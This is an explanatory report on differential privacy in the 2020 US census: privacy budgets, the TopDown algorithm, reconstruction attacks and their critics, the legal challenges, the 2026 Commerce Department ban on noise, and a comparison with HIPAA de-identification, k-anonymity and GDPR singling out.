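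The Bureau collects true answers and adds random errors, called noise, to the counts. This is far more accurate than having everyone randomise their own answer. Changing one person's record changes a count of children in a block by at most 1. To get an epsilon of ln 3, the Bureau could add a random whole number that is 0 with probability 1/2, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/18 each, and so on. If the block has five children, the published count is 5 with probability 1/2. If one of them were an adult, the true count would be 4, and the published count would be 5 with probability 1/6. The ratio of these two probabilities is again 3, but the typical error is only 1.2 people, compared with about 27 for the estimated number of evaders in the tax survey at the same epsilon.

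The guarantee covers only what outsiders learn from a person's own record. A table showing that nearly everyone in a retirement community is over 65 lets a stranger guess a resident's age, whether or not the data include that resident's answers. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) calls this a statistical inference and distinguishes it from an identifying inference, which is possible only because the person's record is in the data. Title 13 does not make this distinction explicitly, but the Bureau's reading fits its wording reasonably well. The law protects data "furnished by" an individual, and a guess that does not depend on a person's answers hardly identifies data that the person furnished.

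### Adding up the privacy loss

Suppose the Bureau published the same count of children in two tables, with fresh noise in each. An attacker could combine them, and the largest ratio would be 3 × 3 = 9. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the two epsilons add. After ten such tables the ratio could reach 3^10, or 59,049, with an epsilon of about 11. This property, called composition, lets an agency set a total privacy-loss budget and divide it among its tables. Swapping had no comparable way to track the risk from many publications.

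Later publications also reduce privacy, and the Census Bureau chose separate settings for the more detailed census file it planned to publish in May 2023. That file repeated six tables from the first release unchanged, which did not reduce privacy further because a copy of a published table reveals nothing new.

For the final system, the Bureau used bell-shaped noise, which makes very large errors rarer, and measured the budget with a related parameter, rho (ρ). Rhos add up across tables just as epsilons do. A value of rho does not correspond to one epsilon, however. It corresponds to a whole range of them, each paired with a small number delta (δ), which the definition adds to the right-hand side of the inequality above. Delta can be read as an upper limit on the chance that the promise made by epsilon fails. One standard conversion is

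ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The Bureau reported epsilons for a delta of 10^−10, or one in ten billion.

### From the nation down to the block

The first file from the 2020 census contains the counts that states use to redraw voting districts. It classifies people by type of residence (eight types), age group (two), Hispanic origin (yes or no) and race (63 combinations), which makes 2,016 categories. Counting each category in each of 5.9 million blocks gives about 11.9 billion counts, far more than there are people in the country, so nearly all of them are zero.

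The Bureau's TopDown Algorithm first makes noisy counts at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. Tracts and block groups are between counties and blocks in size. At each level the algorithm counts the total population, people by race, people by race and age, and so on, down to all 2,016 categories. A count gets less noise when it receives more of the budget.

The algorithm then turns these noisy counts into a consistent set of numbers. It starts with the nation and looks for the non-negative whole numbers that fit the noisy national counts as closely as possible. It fixes those numbers and does the same for the states, whose numbers must add up to the national ones. It then repeats the process for counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, with the numbers at each level adding up to those at the level above.

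Suppose it has fixed the number of people in some category at 6 for a block group with three blocks, and the noisy counts for the blocks are 7, −2 and 3. These add up to 8, and one is negative. The closest non-negative numbers that add up to 6 are 5, 0 and 1. (The real algorithm also weighs the other noisy counts for the same blocks.)

When every block has final numbers, the algorithm writes one artificial record for each person counted, and the Bureau's existing software tabulates these records. The corrections are needed because that software accepts only whole records, which cannot represent fractional or negative counts.

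Working from the top keeps large areas accurate because the Bureau can measure a county's population directly instead of adding up thousands of noisy block counts. When Abowd and colleagues ran the final settings on 2010 data, the average error in total population was 1.75 people for a county and 4.85 for a block.

### Biased corrections and exact figures

The corrections preserve the formal guarantee as long as they use only the noisy counts, because an outsider with those counts could do the same arithmetic. But they introduce bias. Noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, so its errors average out to zero. But when the true count is zero, the algorithm removes the negative errors and can keep the positive ones. With the noise from the example of the children, replacing negative values with zero would add 0.375 people to an empty category on average. A thousand empty categories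 would gain about 375 people, and if the total is fixed, other categories have to lose them.

The same bias appeared in the test on 2010 data, where the algorithm put an average of 2.7 people into each of about 191,000 blocks that had housing but no residents. It tended to overestimate the population of blocks with few residents and underestimate that of blocks with many. The Bureau reduced the bias by estimating total populations first and the detailed categories afterwards, but could not remove it entirely while it required non-negative counts.

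The Bureau also published some figures without any noise:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block, such as prisons, nursing homes and dormitories

The last two are counts of addresses, and the Bureau still added noise to the number of people living at them. It already shared address counts with local officials, who help it keep its address list up to date. State populations determine how many House seats each state gets, and the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for this purpose. Only the number of seats strictly had to stay the same, but the committee considered exact populations more transparent and practical.

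These exceptions break the definition of differential privacy. If two databases differ only in whether one person lives in Ohio or Michigan, their exact state totals differ, so a published total that is certain with one database is impossible with the other. The ratio between the two probabilities is infinite, however small the epsilon for the rest of the file. In practice, an attacker would need to know about almost everyone else in Ohio to learn anything about one resident from the state's total. But the Bureau's published budget does not cover the exact figures it released. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study by outside researchers, describes the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees as "poorly understood".

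### Setting the budget

A procedure can satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0.1 or of 100. The Census Bureau can calculate how much noise each value requires, but the mathematics does not determine which value to choose. For a small test census in 2018, the Bureau set epsilon at 0.25 and warned that the data might not be accurate enough for any purpose other than testing (Census Bureau 2019). It then applied the system it was developing to the 2010 data and published the results so that users could compare them with the original tables.

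| Version | Total ρ | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Test census, 2018 | – | 0.25 |
| Trial releases, October 2019 and May 2020 | – | 6 |
| Trial releases, September and November 2020 | 0.1885 | 4.36 |
| Trial release with the larger budget, April 2021 | 1.095 | 11.14 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 2.63 | 19.61 |

Users complained that the November 2020 data still contained unacceptable errors. Census Bureau officials replied in a newsletter, *New DAS Phase*, that the errors came from the fixed privacy-loss budget and that they would let the budget vary in later runs.

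The Bureau chose the larger April budget by starting from an accuracy target. In at least 95 per cent of areas with 500 or more people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share had to be within five percentage points of its true share. Bureau staff looked for the smallest rho that met this target, starting with the nation and adding one geographic level at a time. They used the 2010 data because tuning the system on the 2020 answers would have revealed something about them.

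After April, demographers and other users asked for still better figures for tribal areas, towns and tracts, for race and ethnicity, and for the share of homes that were occupied. The Census Bureau (2021) met many of these requests in June by changing the algorithm and raising the privacy-loss budget. The final epsilon was 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing, for a total of 19.61. The Bureau refused some users' requests for nearly perfect figures for individual blocks because providing them would have defeated the purpose of the system.

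Abowd and colleagues write that the committee generally tried to minimise the privacy loss once the data were accurate enough. It could instead have decided on the largest privacy loss that Title 13 allowed and accepted the resulting accuracy. Title 13 does not specify whether accuracy or privacy should come first.

The reported totals depend on how the budgets for people and housing are combined. The Bureau added the two epsilons, so its press release gave the April budget as 12.2. The 11.14 in the table comes from adding the rhos first and then converting the sum to epsilon, which Abowd and colleagues consider more accurate. The same method would change the final total from 19.61 to about 18.2.

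### What an epsilon of 17.14 promises

The worst-case guarantee for the data on people rules out very little, because it allows a result to be e^17.14, or about 28 million, times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. If an attacker initially puts the odds that a certain resident belongs to some small group at one in a million, a result could raise those odds to 28 to 1, a probability of nearly 97 per cent.

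The Bureau's defenders reply that the total budget is a poor guide to the protection of any particular fact. Abowd told the court that the Bureau controls the risk by dividing the budget among geographic levels and statistics. The clearest example is a person's exact location. If someone moved to another block in the same block group, no count at a higher level would change, so only the noise in the block counts has to hide the move. The final settings gave the block level only 165/4,099 of the budget for people, or about 4 per cent. That share of the rho of 2.56 is 0.103, which converts to an epsilon of about 3.2 and a ratio of about 24. In the April trial, blocks had received half of a smaller budget, and the ratio for the same fact was about 1,900. The final settings therefore protected people's locations better, even though the total budget had more than doubled.

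The reply is weaker for race, because the algorithm counts people by race at all six levels. Together those counts received about 39 per cent of the budget for people, which gives an epsilon of about 10.7 and a ratio of more than 40,000.

The defenders can also point to delta, because an epsilon of 17.14 describes an unlucky outcome that the noise should almost never produce. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single pair of epsilon and delta gives a very incomplete picture. With bell-shaped noise and a rho of 2.56, the ratio would stay below about 530 in 95 cases out of 100. For the attacker who began with odds of one in a million, a ratio of 530 would raise the probability to only about 0.05 per cent. These calculations all leave out the exact figures, but they make the final settings look much more protective than the figure of 28 million does.

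None of them can settle whether the settings comply with Title 13. Someone has to decide whether a ratio of 24 for a person's block, or 40,000 for a person's race, means that the data "can be identified". Abowd acknowledged in the declaration that the upper limit on the risk "is ultimately a policy decision". Differential privacy replaced a vague legal phrase with a precise comparison of probabilities, but a committee of officials still had to choose the number, which it did by weighing confidentiality against the needs of people who use the data. The choice was at least public. The swapping rate had been secret, but the Bureau could publish the epsilon, how it was divided among the tables, and the computer code without weakening the protection.

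The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, made a different choice under the same statute in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June 2026. The order declares that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies", as quoted by the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026). The Bureau must instead publish less detailed figures or, if nothing else will protect confidentiality, return to withholding tables, the method it moved away from in 1990.

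## The 2020 US census: disputes over accuracy, risk and legality

The Census Bureau's case for abandoning swapping rested largely on an attack its own researchers carried out on the 2010 census. Critics replied that the attack proved much less than the Bureau claimed. Demographers and state officials also feared that noise would spoil figures they needed, and Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from adding it.

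### Rebuilding people from tables

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from that census. These 34 sets count people by sex, age, race and Hispanic origin. Each published count gives an equation, because the number of records with those features must equal it. The researchers gave about five billion such equations to optimisation software, which looked for individual records that satisfied them all.

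One example is a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. One table shows a single man aged 67 to 69, a table of White residents also shows a single man of that age, and another table shows no Hispanic residents, so the man is White and not Hispanic. Similar reasoning leaves only one possible set of 16 records. Anyone with a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages could match the man's record to his name. This doesn't work for every resident, because the block had three women aged 55 to 59, one White and two Black, and the block tables don't show which of the women on the list is White.

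For every block, the researchers also calculated how much two possible solutions could differ. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, only one solution was possible. These blocks contained just 31 per cent of the population, or 97 million people, because small blocks are easier to solve. They had 22 residents on average, compared with 114 in the other blocks. An attacker can repeat the calculation using published data alone, and so learn which blocks have only one solution.

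The 97 million records are exact copies of records in the file the Bureau used to make its tables, but that file already contained the swaps. They also give most adult ages in bands, such as 30 to 34. To find out how often the records revealed real answers, the researchers linked them to lists of named people. One list came from four commercial data companies, and the researchers extracted a better one from the census itself. They then compared the race and ethnicity the attack assigned to each person with that person's original answer.

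The attack correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 95 per cent of a group of 3.4 million people, about 1 per cent of the population. Each person in this group lived in a census block that had been reconstructed exactly, was the only person of their sex and age group there, and differed in race or ethnicity from the block's largest group.

### How much a guess achieves

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. The Bureau had first reported that 46.5 per cent of its rebuilt records matched a real person in the block on age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper generated ages and sexes at random and found that 52.6 per cent matched someone in the block by chance. Giving everyone the block's most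 common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8 per cent of the time. Together, these two guesses would match all four characteristics in 40.9 per cent of cases (0.526 × 0.778).

In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), the computer scientist Paul Francis tried the second guess on data that the Bureau had protected with differential privacy. Using only addresses, he reported an average precision of 75 per cent for 98 per cent of people, and so did better than the Bureau's attack had on the old data. Francis did not conclude that the new data were unsafe. Census tables exist to show who lives where, so any useful table would fail a test that counts such guesses as breaches.

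Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer made a different objection in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023). They argued that many sets of records can fit the same tables, and that even a correct record does not name anybody.

Calculating how far solutions can differ answers the first half of that objection, at least for the 97 million. Abowd and colleagues also found that Ruggles and Van Riper's method wrongly let one real person match several invented ones. If a block has one 34-year-old woman and the random process produces three, the method counts three matches instead of one.

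Their main reply is that averages hide the people most at risk. Suppose 48 of a block's 50 residents are White and two are Asian, and no two residents share both age and sex. Guessing "White" for everyone is right 96 per cent of the time, so the attack can improve on that by only four percentage points, but that improvement comes from correctly identifying the two Asian residents. This is a good answer, although it also narrows the claim. An outsider could have guessed race and ethnicity for most of the 97 million without reconstructing anything, so 3.4 million is the better measure of what the attack achieved.

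Critics can still object that the attacker must already know a person's address, sex and age, and learns only their race, which the neighbours can see. Abowd and colleagues answer that race was only an example. Other census tables could reveal that a couple has adopted a child, that an older person lives alone or that a family has exceeded the occupancy limit in its lease. Their experiment did not test this, because it left out the tables about households.

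*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Public Statistics to Residents of Subsidized Housing* (2024), by Ryan Steed, Diana Qing and Zhiwei Steven Wu, tested the last example. It combined 2010 census tables with public data on subsidised housing and showed that an inexpensive attack could identify households that broke occupancy rules, which can lead to eviction. On synthetic data, random swapping similar to the Bureau's did little to reduce the attack's precision, while a method similar to the 2020 system did reduce it. Swapping probably failed partly because the Bureau swapped households only with others of the same size, so a block with a family of seven in a flat meant for four still had a family of seven after the swap.

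### Two meanings of "identified"

This dispute is partly about what "identified" means in Title 13. Critics read it to mean that a person is identified only if an outsider can pick them out and be reasonably sure of the result. The Bureau counts only what an outsider learns from the person's own record, as in differential privacy.

In the block of 50, removing one White resident's record leaves 47 White people among 49, and a stranger would still guess "White". If the Bureau removed the record of an Asian woman aged 45 to 49, the tables would no longer show anyone like her, and the stranger could no longer make the inference. What the stranger learned about her therefore came from her own answer. The Bureau's reading distinguishes these two cases, but a simple success rate cannot. However, the reading gives no cut-off, since every record changes some table a little.

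Under its own rules for 2010, the Bureau treated the swapped file as confidential. It could publish individual records from the file only as a 10 per cent sample, with further protections, and only for areas of at least 100,000 people. But the tables it published allowed anyone to rebuild complete records for single blocks. The Bureau had therefore disclosed more than its own standard permitted, whichever reading of the statute is right.

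### How much accuracy the noise cost

Researchers who measured the damage disagreed, partly because they studied different versions of the system. In *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States* (2020), Alexis Santos-Lozada, Jeffrey Howard and Ashton Verdery recalculated county death rates using the noisy population counts from the October 2019 trial data. They found dramatic changes for minority groups in small and rural places. For example, if ten people die in a group of 1,000, the death rate is 10 per thousand. If noise lowers the group's count to 800, the calculated rate rises to 12.5 even though the number of deaths is the same.

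In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues compared many computer-drawn district maps based on the April 2021 trial data with maps based on the published 2010 figures. They found that the system tended to undercount precincts with a mix of races or party supporters, and thought it would probably lead states to break the rule that districts must have equal populations. They also found that the noise did not prevent accurate predictions of a person's race from their name and address, which supports Francis's point about guessing.

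The outside study *Census TopDown* was more reassuring about redistricting. Its researchers rebuilt records for Texas, ran versions of the algorithm on them and drew districts. They concluded that the noise would not prevent districts from having tolerably balanced populations or hide racially polarised voting, which courts look for in cases under the Voting Rights Act.

These two results are less contradictory than they look because legal limits on population differences vary by type of district. Courts expect congressional districts in a state to be as nearly equal as practicable, and some states draw them to within one person. An error of 400 people in a district of 760,000 is only 0.05 per cent, but it breaks that standard. State legislative districts may usually differ by up to 10 per cent, so the same error would hardly matter there. Whether the noise was too large depended on these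 limits, which courts had set as if census counts were exact.

Census counts contain errors even without the noise added to protect privacy. The Bureau's follow-up survey suggested that the 2020 census had missed about 3.48 per cent of Florida's population. In *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (2022), Steed and colleagues compared how the two kinds of error affect federal funding for schools with poor pupils. Existing errors in the data misdirected about $1.06 billion a year, and a differentially private method with an epsilon of 0.1, far stricter than the Bureau's, added about $50 million.

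The most useful comparison is with swapping, since the Bureau was never going to publish unprotected data. In *Differential Privacy and Swapping* (2022), Miranda Christ, Sarah Radway and Steven Bellovin proved that swapping causes larger errors in places whose racial make-up differs more from that of the whole population. In their experiments, differential privacy represented minority groups about as accurately as swapping did and protected them better. In *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), Kenny and colleagues used data from the later system and found its accuracy similar to that of swapping. Errors from both methods were generally no larger than those from other sources, but they could be substantial in places with few people. Most of the same researchers had criticised the trial version, so this is strong evidence that the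 larger privacy-loss budget dealt with much of the problem.

### *Alabama v. Department of Commerce*

In March 2021, before the Census Bureau had chosen its final settings, Alabama, Congressman Robert Aderholt and two voters asked a federal court to forbid the use of differential privacy. The Census Act requires the commerce secretary to give each state "tabulations of population" for the areas it needs to draw districts. The State of Alabama (2021) argued in its complaint that deliberately altered counts do not satisfy this duty. It accepted that the Bureau had to protect confidentiality, but said the 2010 methods had done so "extremely well", because nobody outside the Bureau was known to have obtained a particular person's answers from the published data. It considered any differentially private count unlawful, whatever the value of epsilon.

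Swapping complicated this argument, because it had also put people's characteristics in the wrong block. Alabama could point out that swapping left each block's total and voting-age populations unchanged, which are the figures that matter for drawing districts of equal population. But swapping had altered the counts by race, which states also use to comply with the Voting Rights Act.

The Bureau argued that it had two duties and that differential privacy was the most efficient way to meet both. It chose the final privacy budget while the case was pending and told the court that the figures would be accurate enough for redistricting. It also argued that any harm was speculative until the data existed, and that the plaintiffs had waited too long.

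In *Alabama v. United States Department of Commerce* (2021), a three-judge court in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama refused the injunction on 29 June 2021, mostly without deciding what the statute meant. The judges first held that the state could not sue under the law it had relied on, which allows a "person aggrieved" by an unlawful statistical method to sue. The law's definition of that term mentions residents, members of Congress and either house of Congress, but not states. The law did cover Aderholt and the voters, but they had not yet suffered an injury, and nobody knew whether noise would weaken their votes, strengthen them or have no effect.

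One complaint, that the Bureau had adopted the method without following proper procedure, was concrete enough for the court to consider. But the plaintiffs had sued too late to get an emergency order on it, about 42 months after the Bureau announced its plan and 27 months after it published the formal version.

The court said that the individuals might well return to court once the states had their data. The Bureau released the data on 12 August, and the plaintiffs dropped the case on 9 September, according to Democracy Docket's *Alabama Census Data Challenge*. No judge had decided whether a noisy count is a "tabulation of population", or whether Title 13 required anything stronger than swapping.

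### A second suit, four years later

Republican student and youth groups in Florida brought the next challenge in September 2025, and Congressman Byron Donalds joined them in November. They objected to both differential privacy and imputation, the Bureau's practice of estimating how many people lived in dormitories and nursing homes that had not reported a count. They claimed that these methods had deprived Florida of two House seats.

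For differential privacy this claim had an obvious weakness, because the Bureau published state populations, which determine the number of seats, without noise. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not need to discuss that in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), because it held that the plaintiffs had sued too late. They had four years from the Bureau's conduct, which the court found ended by 12 August 2021 at the latest, and they missed the deadline by about a month. They filed a new complaint, which the court dismissed in July 2026 for lack of standing, and they appealed to the Supreme Court (Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* lists the filings).

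The appeal is unlikely to settle the issue. In October the government asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal, although it had banned the disputed method in June. The questions in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* are whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued in time. The justices were due to consider the case on 13 November, but the docket still showed no ruling in late November.

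Both cases have therefore depended largely on timing. Voters could not show an injury before the data were released, and a ruling against the data afterwards could have forced states to redraw their maps. Congress had foreseen this when it passed the law that both groups of plaintiffs used, in which it noted that courts could hardly give meaningful relief once a count was over.

### Visible and hidden error

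Swapping altered the tables of three censuses but caused far less controversy than differential privacy did in 2020. If Kenny and colleagues are right that the two methods performed about equally well, accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that block populations, which swapping had left unchanged, now contained noise, and this was a real loss. The Bureau had also published trial data, so anyone could see how far a town's figures had moved. Many users treated the 2010 tables as the truth when making these comparisons, although swapping had already changed some of the counts by race.

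The Bureau's openness also let researchers estimate the error that swapping had added to the official 2010 tables. The Bureau had released noisy counts made from the original 2010 records, before any swapping, and had published the size of the noise. Kenny and colleagues compared these counts with the official tables, allowed for the known noise, and attributed the remaining difference to swapping.

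The Data Foundation, a research group that promotes the use of government data, observes that "a policy choice can hide inside technical work". The swapping rate was such a choice, and keeping it secret protected the Bureau from argument. Once the Bureau published epsilon, opponents had a number to attack, and the Bureau had to defend a trade-off it had previously made in private. This openness was a clear improvement for people who use the data, but it probably made the method harder to keep.

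### Plans for 2030

The Department of Commerce's order of June 2026 defines noise infusion as modifying data "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". Swapping arguably falls outside this definition because it exchanges real records. However, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) treats both swapping and synthetic data as banned, so Alabama's preferred alternative is no longer available either.

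The order prefers "coarsening", which includes rounding and merging categories. If the Bureau rounds to the nearest five, a block with seven residents appears to have five. Rounding is not random, but the published number is still not the true count, so Alabama's objection would apply to rounding too. Exact block totals would avoid that objection, but they would reveal a household's size if it is the only one on its block.

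Coarse figures can also be open to reconstruction. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, gives an example with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Dwork helped to invent differential privacy and so has a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Suppose the statistics always combine two firms:

| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in South Bend | 20 |
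| Both breweries | 32 |
| North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, the two publicly owned firms | 28 |

Adding the last two totals gives 60, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and both South Bend firms once. Subtracting South Bend's 20 leaves 40, twice the brewery's workforce, so the brewery has 20 employees, although no table shows that figure separately. The Bureau could withhold one of the totals to prevent this calculation, but then it would publish less.

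Dwork and the other signatories also attribute the ban to politics. They cite the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director. The group had complained that under differential privacy "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", even if the census asked about citizenship. Preventing that kind of inference is close to what Title 13 requires. The Bureau attributes the ban to concerns that noise raised about accuracy and trust. The order leaves Title 13 in force and requires the Bureau to evaluate the law that applies to each product before releasing it.

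The ban does not affect the 2020 data already published. The Census Bureau plans to release trial data for 2030 in mid-2027 and to move the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, to permitted methods by 2029. It acknowledges that these methods can reduce the detail for small areas and small groups. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart 2026) reports that the bureau's leaders said at a meeting in August 2026 that they were not discontinuing any data products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that they also conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish.

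Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the losses may include redistricting data. In September the administration also proposed removing the questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census (Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*). Without those questions, the census would not collect the kind of answers that the simulated attack exposed, but states would lose the counts they use to check whether new districts comply with the Voting Rights Act.

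## Anonymity and erasure in privacy law: attempts to prove compliance

No judge in the census cases decided what it takes to identify someone from published data. Hospitals, universities and companies face the same question, because many privacy laws let them share personal data freely once it is anonymous. US health regulators answered it partly with a checklist. Some computer scientists have tried to state the legal requirement as a mathematical condition and prove which techniques meet it.

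### The health-privacy safe harbour

US medical records rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) stop applying to data once a hospital has "de-identified" it. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the Department of Health and Human Services, describes two ways to do this. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is "very small", which the department does not define numerically. Or the hospital can use the "safe harbour" and remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs.

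Parts of the list are numerical. A hospital may publish the year of an admission but not the month, and it must put everyone aged 90 or over into a single group. It may keep the first three digits of a five-digit ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Otherwise it must replace them with 000.

The department's guidance uses the 2000 census to list 17 three-digit areas that are too small. The department published the guidance in November 2012, according to Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*. It promised to update the list when newer figures came out, but the page still shows the old one. The rule requires current census data, so a hospital that copies the list could break the rule.

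The list works well against the attack that inspired it. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched the medical records of Massachusetts state employees to a public voter register, as Nissim (2021) recounts in *Privacy*. The records had no names, but they included each patient's postcode, date of birth and sex. HHS cites estimates that this combination is unique for over half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and a three-digit postcode are unique for only about 0.04 per cent. (In a country of 330 million, that is still about 130,000 people.)

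A hospital also loses the safe harbour if it has "actual knowledge" that the remaining data could identify a patient, for example because a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university. But HHS says that a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because its staff have read studies in which researchers re-identified similar data. HHS wanted a simple method, and the safe harbour therefore does not become stricter as attacks improve.

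Doctors' notes can reveal information about a patient that the list of identifiers doesn't cover. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note from which software has removed the date of birth and postcode, but which still says that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. Neither fact is on the list, but a reader can infer from them that she is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area.

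To measure the risk of re-identifying patients, researchers took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital and redacted them with standard software. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient or note, including sex, borough, and the month and year of the note. They looked up patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At best this found the right patient 0.34 per cent of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each fact.

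The experiment assumed that the attacker already had a database of all the hospital's patients, which few attackers would have. But a real attacker could use a stronger model and would not have to choose at random among the matches. The model recovered patients' sex more than 99.7 per cent of the time, but this matters less than it appears to because the safe harbour lets hospitals publish a patient's sex. The borough predictions are more troubling because the rule forbids publishing the borough, and the model predicted it nearly as well from redacted notes as from the originals.

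### k-anonymity and singling out

A list of identifiers does not depend on the data. Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a condition that does. A table is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on the columns that an outsider might already know, called quasi-identifiers. To achieve this, software deletes values or makes them less precise. Nissim gives an example with k = 2:

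| Original record | Published record |
|---|---|
| ZIP 23456, aged 55, female, COVID | ZIP 23456, any age, female, COVID |
| ZIP 23456, aged 42, female, COVID | ZIP 23456, any age, female, COVID |
| ZIP 12345, aged 30, male, cystic fibrosis | ZIP 1234*, aged 30–39, any sex, lung disease |
| ZIP 12346, aged 33, female, asthma | ZIP 1234*, aged 30–39, any sex, lung disease |

Someone who knows a 42-year-old woman in ZIP 23456 can no longer tell which of the first two records is hers. But both records list COVID, so anyone who knows she is in the table learns her diagnosis. Later refinements of k-anonymity require some variety in the sensitive column.

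Whether such tables count as anonymous matters under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it covers personal data but not anonymous data. Its explanatory text says that to decide whether someone is identifiable, one should consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". The GDPR does not define singling out, but the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators that advised on the previous law, had described it as isolating records that identify an individual. In a 2014 opinion, the Working Party concluded that singling out was no longer a risk with k-anonymity and "may not" be one with differential privacy.

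### Cohen and Nissim's definition

In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2020) tried to make this notion testable. They started by defining isolation. An attacker studies a data release and writes a description, such as "born on 15 March", which isolates someone if it fits exactly one record in the original data.

Isolation alone cannot be the harm, because an attacker can often achieve it without looking at the release. Suppose the data cover 365 people with random birthdays, and ignore leap years. The probability that exactly one of them was born on 15 March is

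365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

No technique can prevent this, since it works even if nobody publishes anything. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker's success with what a blind guess would achieve. If a description fits a randomly chosen member of the population with probability w, its weight, then a blind guess isolates someone among n people with probability

n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1)

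The description "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch, concert pianist" might fit one person in 100 million. Someone guessing blindly with it would isolate one of the 365 people in the data about once in 274,000 attempts. If an attacker who has seen the release succeeds 10 per cent of the time with equally specific descriptions, the release must have revealed something about particular people.

Under their definition, a technique is secure against "predicate singling out" if no attacker can use its output to isolate a record much more often than a blind guess would. They concentrate on descriptions with negligible weight, meaning weight that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the number of records, n, grows.

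The mathematical requirement is deliberately easier to meet than the law's. It assumes that the data are a random sample of the population and that the attacker knows nothing about the people in the data except what the release shows. Real attackers often know more. A technique that cannot stop this weak attacker therefore does not meet the GDPR's requirement, though one that can may still fall short of the law for other reasons.

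### Why k-anonymity fails the definition

A k-anonymous table gives an attacker most of a description that singles out one person. If the table has many columns, the values shared by a group of five matching records might fit only one person in 100 million. The attacker then adds a condition that about one in five members of the group will satisfy, such as a postcode ending in 0 or 1 when the last digit has been deleted. The probability that exactly one of the five satisfies it is 5 × 1/5 × (4/5)^4, or 41 per cent. For larger groups, with the condition adjusted to the group's size, the probability approaches 37 per cent. An equally specific description chosen without seeing the table would almost never single anyone out.

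Differential privacy prevents this by limiting how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. If one person's record were replaced with that of a stranger from the same population before the release, the attacker's description would be independent of the original person, so it would fit them with a probability of at most w. Restoring the true record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε. Summing over n people gives a probability of at most n × w × e^ε that the attacker isolates someone.

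For the pianist and an epsilon of ln 3, the limit is about one in 91,000. At an epsilon of 17.14, which the Census Bureau reported for its 2020 data on people, the formula gives a number above 100, so it rules out nothing. Cohen and Nissim's theorem holds for any fixed epsilon as the data grow, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether a particular epsilon is small enough for a particular dataset.

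The definition has a weakness that differential privacy does not share. An exact count, such as the number of vegans in the data, is secure by itself, but an attacker can combine a fairly small number of exact counts to isolate someone. A regulator who approved tables one at a time could therefore approve a set that is unsafe as a whole.

Nissim calls it a "legal theorem" that k-anonymity does not prevent singling out as the GDPR requires, and so does not make data anonymous under the GDPR. This contradicts the Working Party's opinion, and Nissim admits that the conflict puts the approach "under stress". Nissim argues that claims about compliance should be open to mathematical refutation, and objects to treating the regulators' opinion as correct by definition and rejecting the model, because nobody could then ever show that k-anonymity fails.

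The Working Party counted it as singling out when four time-stamped locations were enough to distinguish 95 per cent of the people in a dataset, although nobody had linked them to names. This makes it difficult for a lawyer to argue that an attacker who isolates a nameless record has not identified anyone. A better argument is that Cohen and Nissim's attacker succeeds less than half the time and cannot tell which attempts worked, so the attack hardly seems to be a means "reasonably likely to be used".

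### Later attacks

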